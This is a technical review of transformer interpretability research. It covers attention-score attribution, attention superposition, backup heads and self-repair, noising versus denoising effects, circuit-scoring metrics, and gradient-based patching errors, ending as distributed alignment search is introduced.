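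Circuits made of components can include the matching step, because the model recomputes its attention whenever a researcher changes a head's input. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. They gave queries, keys and values separate edges, then went through the edges one at a time, replacing what each carried with its average. The resulting circuit included the step in which the second attention block matches the current state with its earlier occurrences. Such a circuit shows which blocks are involved but not which features matched.

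The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the token "B" itself, but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the answer. Ameisen and colleagues then found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but how they affected attention remained a guess. Ameisen and colleagues found many other prompts where frozen attention made the graph "essentially useless".

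### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

The missing information is available in principle, because a head's attention score is a simple function of two vectors. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score between position $i$, which provides the query, and position $j$, which provides the key, is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_i$ if $x_j$ is fixed and vice versa. A dictionary writes each vector as a sum of features plus an error, $x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + \varepsilon_i$ and $x_j = \sum_n b_n f_n + \varepsilon_j$. Multiplying out gives

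$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n \;+\; \text{terms containing } \varepsilon_i \text{ or } \varepsilon_j$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, so a query feature's effect on the score depends on which key features are present. An ordinary edge from one node to another can't represent this dependence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses a similar expansion to describe heads with readable rules, in which a pair of features at two positions makes some output feature more or less likely.

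With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 terms for one pair of tokens. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs in which a token attends to itself or an earlier one, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would produce about 300 million terms. Adding up the terms that share a feature reduces 10,000 terms to 200 totals but doesn't show which features matched. Errors also matter more than in an ordinary edge because they enter on both sides. If features supply 80% of what the head reads at each position, and the errors point the same way, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score.

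Even a complete explanation of one score doesn't explain the attention pattern. The softmax compares the score with those for all the other positions:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4 and ten other tokens have a score of 0. "Sally" then gets 85% of the attention. If one of the other scores rises to 5, the share for "Sally" falls to 26%, although none of the terms in its own score have changed. A term that adds the same amount to every position's score has no effect on the pattern, however large it is. A researcher who lists the largest terms for one pair of tokens could therefore put a term with no effect at the top and miss the reason another token got little attention.

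### Adding attention back to the graph

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) computed these pair terms, called QK attributions, for Haiku. The researchers also needed to know which heads to examine, because an edge in an attribution graph adds up the effects of all the heads and chains of heads that could carry it. If each layer has 12 heads and a route that bypasses them, two features separated by ten attention blocks have $13^{10}$, or nearly 140 billion, routes between them, not counting the choice of intermediate positions.

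To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so each edge crosses a single attention block. The part of the edge that passes through head $h$, from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, is

$$a_s\, a_t\; v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s\; A^h_{ts}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' directions and $A^h_{ts}$ is how much the target's position attends to the source's. Once this quantity, the head loading, has identified the heads that carry an edge, QK attributions help explain why they attended there.

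The drawback is that, unlike with transcoders, edges through MLP blocks are not linear and may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the given prompt. Kamath and colleagues had tried two alternatives that replace or reconstruct the attention outputs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally", even though the intervention left the heads' OV parts unchanged and they could still have copied "Sally". This is direct evidence that the features influence the prediction through attention scores, which the frozen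 graph leaves out.

Other prompts showed several matches at once. After "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" because "Mary" matches features for the token after "Mary" and, separately, because both positions have features for an aunt's or uncle's name. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), Haiku uses heads that attend partly because of "opposite" features on the query side. Suppressing those features made it predict words such as "faible" ("weak") instead of "grand".

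For the World War II question, QK attributions largely confirmed the earlier guess. The relevant heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, but more so when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945. The "correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

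### When the choice of head carries the answer

The clearest case is a prompt that asks Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says red. Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties, and tracing back from "No" leads to one for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from "banana" features and generic noun features at the same token. These inputs differ slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers.

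Kamath and colleagues describe two groups of attention heads. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The two groups' OV circuits turn much the same information about the noun into different verdicts, so the answer depends on which heads carry it. Changing one "yellow" feature and one "red" feature on the query side shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

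The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the second operand. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first works out the sum, or the banana's colour, and then compares it with the one stated. A graph that shows only the copied content would miss the comparison that determines the answer.

### Binding vectors

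Some information may serve only to direct attention. Ameisen and colleagues mention this as another possible explanation of the direct path from the token "B" in the multiple-choice graph. They cite Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding ID vectors, which mark items that belong together. "B" and "1945" would share one vector, and "A" and "1776" another.

Suppose the streams at these tokens are

$$x_{\text{B}} = f_{\text{B}} + \beta_2, \qquad x_{1945} = f_{1945} + \beta_2$$

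and the streams for the other two options contain $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$. If the last position has obtained $\beta_2$ from "1945", a head there can use it to find the matching letter. With a score of 4 for the letter that has $\beta_2$ and 0 for the other two, "B" gets 96% of the attention. If the OV part ignores the binding vectors, the head copies only $f_{\text{B}}$.

Removing $\beta_2$ from the last position would leave the head attending equally to all three letters. Replacing it with $\beta_1$ would make the head copy "A". But with frozen attention, the graph shows no influence from $\beta_2$ through this head, because none of the copied content comes from it. The vectors would also be hard to interpret from examples, because they act as arbitrary labels. Swapping $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ everywhere would not change the answer, and tokens that share a vector need not be related in meaning.

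This mechanism may contribute to Haiku's multiple-choice answers. The "correct answer" features account for part of the behaviour but don't rule the mechanism out, and Kamath and colleagues list binding as a topic for future work.

### From one prompt to all text

A head's role on one prompt can differ from its role elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for studying individual heads over a wide range of text and applies it to Haiku. The head that selects multiple-choice answers also takes part in classifying sentiment and in dialogues between two speakers, apparently by finding content that the model has marked as relevant. The features for these markings point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

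Another head shows how poorly individual QK attributions can generalise. The tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. On individual examples, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

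Heads can also attend to a token because of information that an earlier head has put there. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to "a". The later head tends to attend from one place to another that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 test sentences, it attended more from a country's name to a foreign city than to any of that country's own cities. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original passage reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, which also don't match the Zambian features, the median was only 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of what the head does.

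Current methods still do not fully account for competition between positions. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not have detected such a rule. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, but still have to identify the important ones by hand.

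### Attention superposition

QK attributions are calculated one head at a time, but a single head may be the wrong unit of analysis. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "attention superposition" for the hypothesis that one attention behaviour can be spread over several heads and that each head takes part in several behaviours.

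Explaining each head's attention pattern separately could mislead. Suppose two heads each give half their attention to "Sally" and half to "sad". Along some output direction, the first head writes +1 for each word, while the second writes +1 for "Sally" and −1 for "sad". Weighted by attention, the contributions from "Sally" add up to 1 and those from "sad" cancel. Explaining either head's pattern on its own would require a reason for attending to "sad", even though that attention has no net effect on the heads' combined output along this direction.

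Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for attention superposition in *Progress on Attention* by training a transcoder-like dictionary whose features move information between tokens. Each feature could use a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also looked worse, attending more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues call these results preliminary and a moderate update towards the attention superposition hypothesis.

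He et al. trained a replacement for attention layers called Lorsa. Each Lorsa layer has thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction, and only a few are active on each token. About 25% of Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour spread over several of the original heads. For example, one Lorsa head that predicts a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M.

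Both of those heads perform induction, however. This measurement would count a readable job as spread out if two heads both did it, and restricting a dictionary to one head would make it fit worse, even if neither head were hard to interpret. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that the behaviour make sense only when several heads are considered together. They suspect that such cases exist but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They also point out that a head with several unrelated functions doesn't prove superposition. Unlike an MLP neuron, a head can write each result in a different direction, so later components can distinguish the results without help from other heads.

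Better units may still be hard to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce attention patterns with features that each match one query direction with one key direction, but could not do so accurately with a reasonably small number of active features. Lorsa's performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of its QK part, so they kept that part as large as in the original heads. Luger and colleagues think some behaviours may need many dimensions even when isolated from everything else.

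Tools for open models have begun to include attention. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on such models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) that by April 2026 the research group OpenMOSS had combined Lorsa with transcoders, and the website Neuronpedia could generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs have nodes for attention and list the pairs of features that contribute most to each node's attention. But Lorsa learns its own QK weights, so the features that make it attend to a token may not be the ones that make the original heads attend to it. As with transcoders, checking this requires intervening on the original model.

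One can also change the model, as in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which describes further training that makes GPT-2's attention sparse. Accounting for 90% of an edge in the attribution graph took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model than in the original. This makes the sparse model easier to trace, but it doesn't explain how the original computes the same edge.

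The number of heads that seem to be involved also depends on the experiment. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the others, they needed fewer than half as many. They think that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start doing so.

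## Backup components and effects that appear only jointly

When Kamath and colleagues stopped some of Haiku's heads from attending to "Sally", heads in later layers seem to have taken over. Compensation like this skews the results of any method that removes components one at a time, because removing a component can barely change the output on a prompt even when that component was mainly responsible for the output.

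### Two gates

Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B, which are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. If the output is 1 whenever A or B is on and 0 otherwise, switching off either one alone in the clean run changes nothing, but switching off both takes the output from 1 to 0. A search that tests each component by removing it alone would score both at zero and leave them out of the circuit.

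If the output requires both A and B, removal identifies both components, because switching off either one takes the output to 0. Restoring one component at a time in the corrupted run identifies neither, because the output stays at 0 with only A or only B switched on. Switching on both restores the output completely.

Putting a corrupted value into a clean run is called noising, and putting a clean value into a corrupted run is called denoising. The two tests agree for a gate that simply adds its inputs:

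| Output | Drop when A is removed (noising) | Gain when A alone is restored (denoising) | Drop when both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analysed the completeness of circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they showed standard discovery methods can omit OR-like paths, and that they recovered these paths by combining noising with denoising.

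### Natural and pure indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate variable, has a name for what each test measures. Let $Y(a)$ be the output on the clean prompt and $Y(a')$ the output on the corrupted one. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output on the clean prompt with component $M$ set to its corrupted value. Noising then measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE):

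$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The names can confuse, because Judea Pearl introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001 for what interpretability researchers now call the pure one.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two differ by an interaction term:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

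This term measures how much the effect of $M$ depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is −1 for the OR gate, +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the sum. In a transformer, the effect of any component can depend on the rest of the model, because the residual stream carries information around every component.

Components can interact without an explicit gate. Suppose $M$ adds 2 to the stream on the clean prompt and everything else adds 3, while both add 0 on the corrupted prompt. A later component squares the total. Removing $M$ from the clean run lowers the output from 25 to 9, a drop of 16, while restoring $M$ alone in the corrupted run raises it from 0 to 4. The interaction is the difference, 12. If the later component multiplied the total by a constant instead, the interaction would be zero. In general, the interaction depends on how much the change of prompt moves $M$, how much it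 moves everything else, and how curved the downstream function is.

Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the two prompts are nearly the same. To check, Vaidyanathan and Arbour's team ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising effect and by denoising effect, then compared the rankings. For subject–verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the indirect-object task, in which the model must work out which of two people receives something, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had no repeated name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with no repeated name was only 0.15.

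Some benchmarks would fail to reveal this problem. Researchers often test discovery methods on small transformers compiled from a program, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs.

### The backup name movers

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, which Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads called name movers copy the name to the output. Gong and colleagues found that the logit for the right name exceeded that for the wrong one by 2.57 on average, and that removing all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29.

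Eight other heads make up most of the difference. Their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. Removing both the name movers and these backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing whole groups of heads, guided by hypotheses about what each group did. A search without such hypotheses would have many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form about 178 million groups of three.

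Some of the compensation comes from heads that stop lowering the margin. GPT-2 small has two heads that normally lower it, called negative name movers. Later research partly explained the backup behaviour by copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers already favour. When the name movers are removed, there is less to suppress. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that one of the negative heads normally lowers the margin by 1.25 but raises it by 0.27 after this removal.

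"Backup" also covers more than one kind of head. Only four of the eight behave like name movers, and if they were simply redundant, each should matter more after the name movers are removed. For three of the four, the effect changed by at most 0.02, so they may be doing the same job as the name movers all the time instead of taking over only after the removal. Among the rest, one head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

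### Self-repair in ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, they measured how much each layer's output adds directly to the top token's logit, and how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though disruption to later layers would be expected to add to it.

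In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Later MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so this kind of redundancy can develop without it. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the later layer also supplies the other information that the ablated layer would have provided.

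Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes while they processed ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

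"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair for many late heads, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's removal, and the model did better without the head. So no fixed correction factor could recover a head's importance from the damage its removal causes.

Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from normalisation. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one makes the stream's vector shorter, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after removal of a head in the last layer, then

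$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

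Later components contribute the rest, including a small set of MLP neurons that differs from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally cancel part of what the head writes, and cancel less when the head is removed. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, normalisation seems to matter less than Rushing and Nanda's average suggests. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backups still grew about 80% as much.

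An attribution graph can't reproduce the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation or attention, because its local replacement model freezes both. The predicted effect of removing a feature should therefore be too large wherever the original model compensates through either mechanism.

### Holding the backups still

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow a solution from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

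In a transformer, the facts held fixed are the outputs of components downstream of the one under test. Vaidyanathan and Urbaniak's team call these components witnesses. With witnesses $W$, the natural indirect effect becomes

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a) - Y\big(a,\, M(a'),\, W(a)\big)$$

In a simple example, a primary component outputs $P = 1$ on the clean prompt, a backup outputs $\max(0,\, 1 - 2P)$, and the final output is their sum. Removing the primary alone changes the backup from 0 to 1, so the final output stays at 1. If we pin the backup at its clean value of 0, removing the primary reduces the final output to 0, and the primary receives full credit.

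The same thing happens in GPT-2. When scored alone, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14, so a ranking by this score would put the backups first. When the score averaged over sets and pinned witnesses, the primaries rose to 1.16 and the backups fell to 0.60.

However, pinning every downstream component to its clean output limits the score to what the tested component writes directly to the final logits. A head that matters because later heads read its output would score near zero. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin, so *Slaying the Hydra* defines its score as an average over many sets of witnesses.

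### Learning which sets to test

Averaging over sets for every component would be too slow in a large model. The paper's search method, JuntaLearner, instead gives each head a number that determines how likely the method is to include it in a set. At each step, it draws several sets, patches all the heads in each set together, and measures the effect. It then adjusts the numbers so that sets with larger effects are more likely to be drawn.

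The sets start large and shrink. On Llama-3.1-8B, they contained 142 heads at first, then 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. A large set is likely to contain both a primary head and its backups, so patching it can produce an effect that patching any single head does not. The smaller sets help identify which heads in a successful large set were responsible.

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, starts from a known set of primary components $\mathcal{S}$ and looks for their backups. It measures how much removing a candidate $u$ changes the output, first with $\mathcal{S}$ present and then with $\mathcal{S}$ removed:

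$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}\big(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(\delta z_u\big)$$

Here $\delta z$ is the change in the logits, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance measure that Turner, Wu and Batson used for interference weights, without the factor of one half.

Gong and colleagues prove that scoring each component only in the intact model can't always find backups. Suppose the earlier example also has a useless component whose output is always 0. It differs from the backup only when the primary is removed. In the intact model, both output 0, removing either one changes nothing, and the final output has the same slope with respect to both.

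On the GPT-2 circuit, co-ablation ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. When co-ablation started from the wrong primary heads, using sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that three of the backups don't grow when the name movers are removed. Different methods might explain this. Gong and colleagues set the removed heads' outputs to zero and measured changes in the whole output distribution, while *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* patched in values from another prompt and measured only the margin between the two names. Eight heads can also rank high on average without each of them growing.

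To test whether the heads they found compensate for missing name movers, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs. Freezing these heads lowered the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and about 0.27 for random heads. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups also reduced the error in the circuit's response to losing its name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24.

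The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The co-ablation score agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads added to a circuit for repeated text using the score always helped more than random heads, but they helped more than the model's next most obvious heads for that task in only five.

The three approaches need different prior knowledge. Co-ablation needs the correct primary set, and the method of Chen and colleagues specifies the possible kinds of interaction in advance. JuntaLearner needs neither, but its ranking of heads doesn't distinguish primary heads from backups.

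### What a circuit score measures

A circuit can be faithful even if the model doesn't need it. In the "A or B" gate, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but removing A leaves the output unchanged. The same circuit has zero faithfulness in an "A and B" gate, even though removing A eliminates the output.

*Slaying the Hydra* therefore adds a measure of necessity, called kill. If the model scores $b$ normally, $b'$ with all candidate heads patched, and $r$ with only the circuit patched, then

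$$\mathrm{Kill} = \frac{b - r}{b - b'}$$

Kill can exceed 1, as it does for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Patching the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, which gives a kill of about 1.29. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that the other 118 heads add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is missing. Describing them as simply helpful or harmful would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

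A circuit can also have high kill because it contains components that every task needs. To measure specificity, *Slaying the Hydra* patches one task's circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtracts the average damage:

$$\mathrm{Net} = \min(1, \mathrm{Kill}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max(0, \mathrm{Kill}_j)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of other tasks.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. How this affects a method's overall score depends on how researchers summarise faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods that Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses both the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards values above 1, and the area between the curve and 1, which penalises them.

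The choice of summary can reverse which method does better. Matryoshka Attribution, a 2026 method trained to find faithful circuits, outperformed JuntaLearner on MIB by the first summary, mostly because of overshoot. By the second, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0, after conversion to a scale on which a perfect total across the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task is 12.

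Neither summary gives extra weight to small circuits. The main tests in *Slaying the Hydra* use a third, which gives small circuits more weight and counts any value above 1 as 1.

### Results on three models

The tests covered GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence, and keeping track of which object is in which box. Averaged over all fifteen combinations, the scores were:

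| Method | Necessity (kill) | Faithfulness | Specificity (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each combination | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged gradient | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

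The first row overstates JuntaLearner's performance, because Vaidyanathan and Urbaniak's team chose its settings separately for each model, task and metric, using the score on that same metric. With one setting per model, its average advantage over patching one head at a time was at most 0.01. On GPT-2 small, where backup components are best documented, several methods scored within a few hundredths of each other.

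Interactions may matter less for deciding which heads belong in a circuit than for deciding what each one does. In GPT-2 small, the strongest name mover ranks first among all heads by pure indirect effect but twelfth by natural indirect effect. The second ranking is a misleading measure of the head's role, but a 26-head circuit chosen by it would still include the head.

JuntaLearner did better on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where its default setting beat the other methods on all three measures when the tasks were pooled. On the slowest task it took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models it was slower than exact patching.

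The default settings didn't pin any witnesses. Pinning all eligible downstream heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved specificity but reduced necessity and faithfulness. Starting with large sets and shrinking them worked better on every model than training on single heads throughout. The tests therefore support searching over sets more strongly than they support pinning, even though pinning corrected the ranking of GPT-2's name movers. When a primary and its backup are in the same set, patching the set already exposes their joint effect, so pinning may add little.

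### Circuits that every task shares

Some methods have negative specificity scores, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and MLP blocks share components across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Removing such components damages almost anything the model does. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP block alone stops the model from doing any of the tasks in *Slaying the Hydra*, so the paper's necessity and specificity scores use only heads.

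Excluding shared components doesn't necessarily isolate the mechanism for a task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in one task's circuit that weren't in another's, performance on other tasks usually fell at least as much as performance on the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, which vary from prompt to prompt, were specific to their task by a margin of 27 to 29 percentage points of accuracy. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of dictionary features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts. Switching from neurons to dictionary features therefore didn't produce a circuit that was both specific to a task and stable across its prompts.

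### Dependence on the ablation

All of these scores also depend on what replaces the removed activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in 2024 that measures of circuit faithfulness are not robust, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* cites their work as evidence that these measures vary widely between ablation methods and between sets of prompts.

In the indirect-object task, for example, the circuit has four induction heads that help detect the repeated name. If the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, noising places all four among the top 26, with one ranked second. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, none of the four is in the top 26, because a name is still repeated and their outputs hardly change.

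Replacing activations with zeros can also change logits through normalisation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing its output could raise the correct token's logit even when the head was contributing positively to it. No later head or MLP block could have compensated, so normalisation alone caused the increase. Two circuits' scores are therefore comparable only if the prompts and the ablation are the same. Li and Subramani, however, reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead of zeros.

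### Why gradients miss components

Exact patching would need a separate run for each of the 2.7 billion neuron activations that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model computes on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, the gradient approximation used in edge attribution patching, estimates the effects of all these activations with two forward passes and one backward pass.

*AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) identifies two ways this gradient approximation produces false negatives. One is attention saturation, where a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. Suppose that token has an attention score of 8 and the only other token has a score of 0. Lowering the 8 to −2 reduces the first token's share of attention from 99.97% to 12%, but the gradient at the clean prompt predicts a fall of only 0.3 percentage points, about 260 times too small. Kramár et al. avoid this error by recomputing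 the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the computation.

The other kind of false negative comes from compensation. Suppose removing a component directly lowers the output by 1.0, but later layers restore 0.9, so the true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the restored part by 10%, to 0.99, the component's estimated effect falls to 0.01, a tenth of its true value, and the component may drop out of the circuit.

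To prevent this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the compensating layer removes the cancellation, so at least one estimate is large. This requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

More accurate gradients don't solve the problem of dormant backups, because the effect they estimate is close to zero in the intact model. In Gong and colleagues' tests, the improved gradient method ranked backups correctly 67% of the time. When they applied it with and without the primary name movers and took the difference, the figure rose to 94%, almost the same as for exact co-ablation.

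Kramár and colleagues also propose a check for components their method has missed. They set aside the components with the largest estimated effects and patch the rest in random subsets. This can reveal some redundancy, but the chance of finding it falls quickly as the number of backups grows. If a random subset contains half of the remaining components, it includes both inputs of an "A or B" gate about a quarter of the time. For a gate with eleven interchangeable inputs, as many as GPT-2's name movers and backups combined, only about one subset in 2,000 would include all of them.

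## Variables spread across many units, and whether an explanation is unique

A search over sets of heads can find components that matter only jointly, but it includes or excludes each head as a whole. A variable can also take up a small part of many units, each of which carries other variables too. Barez and colleagues recount that Hinton and others discussed in 1986 how a network can distribute its representation of a concept across many units.

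Suppose a model represents whether the subject is plural along a direction that gives equal weight to 100 neurons. Patching one of these neurons from a plural sentence into a singular one moves the value only 1% of the way towards plural. If the verb changes only once the value has moved more than halfway, at least 51 of the neurons must be patched together to change it. A search that tests neurons one at a time would probably find none of them. A dictionary might have a single feature for the direction, but it is trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, so it might instead divide the direction among several features.

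### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding such directions. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis as a causal model, a small algorithm with intermediate variables that the network might compute. DAS then looks for a part of the activation space that behaves like each variable.

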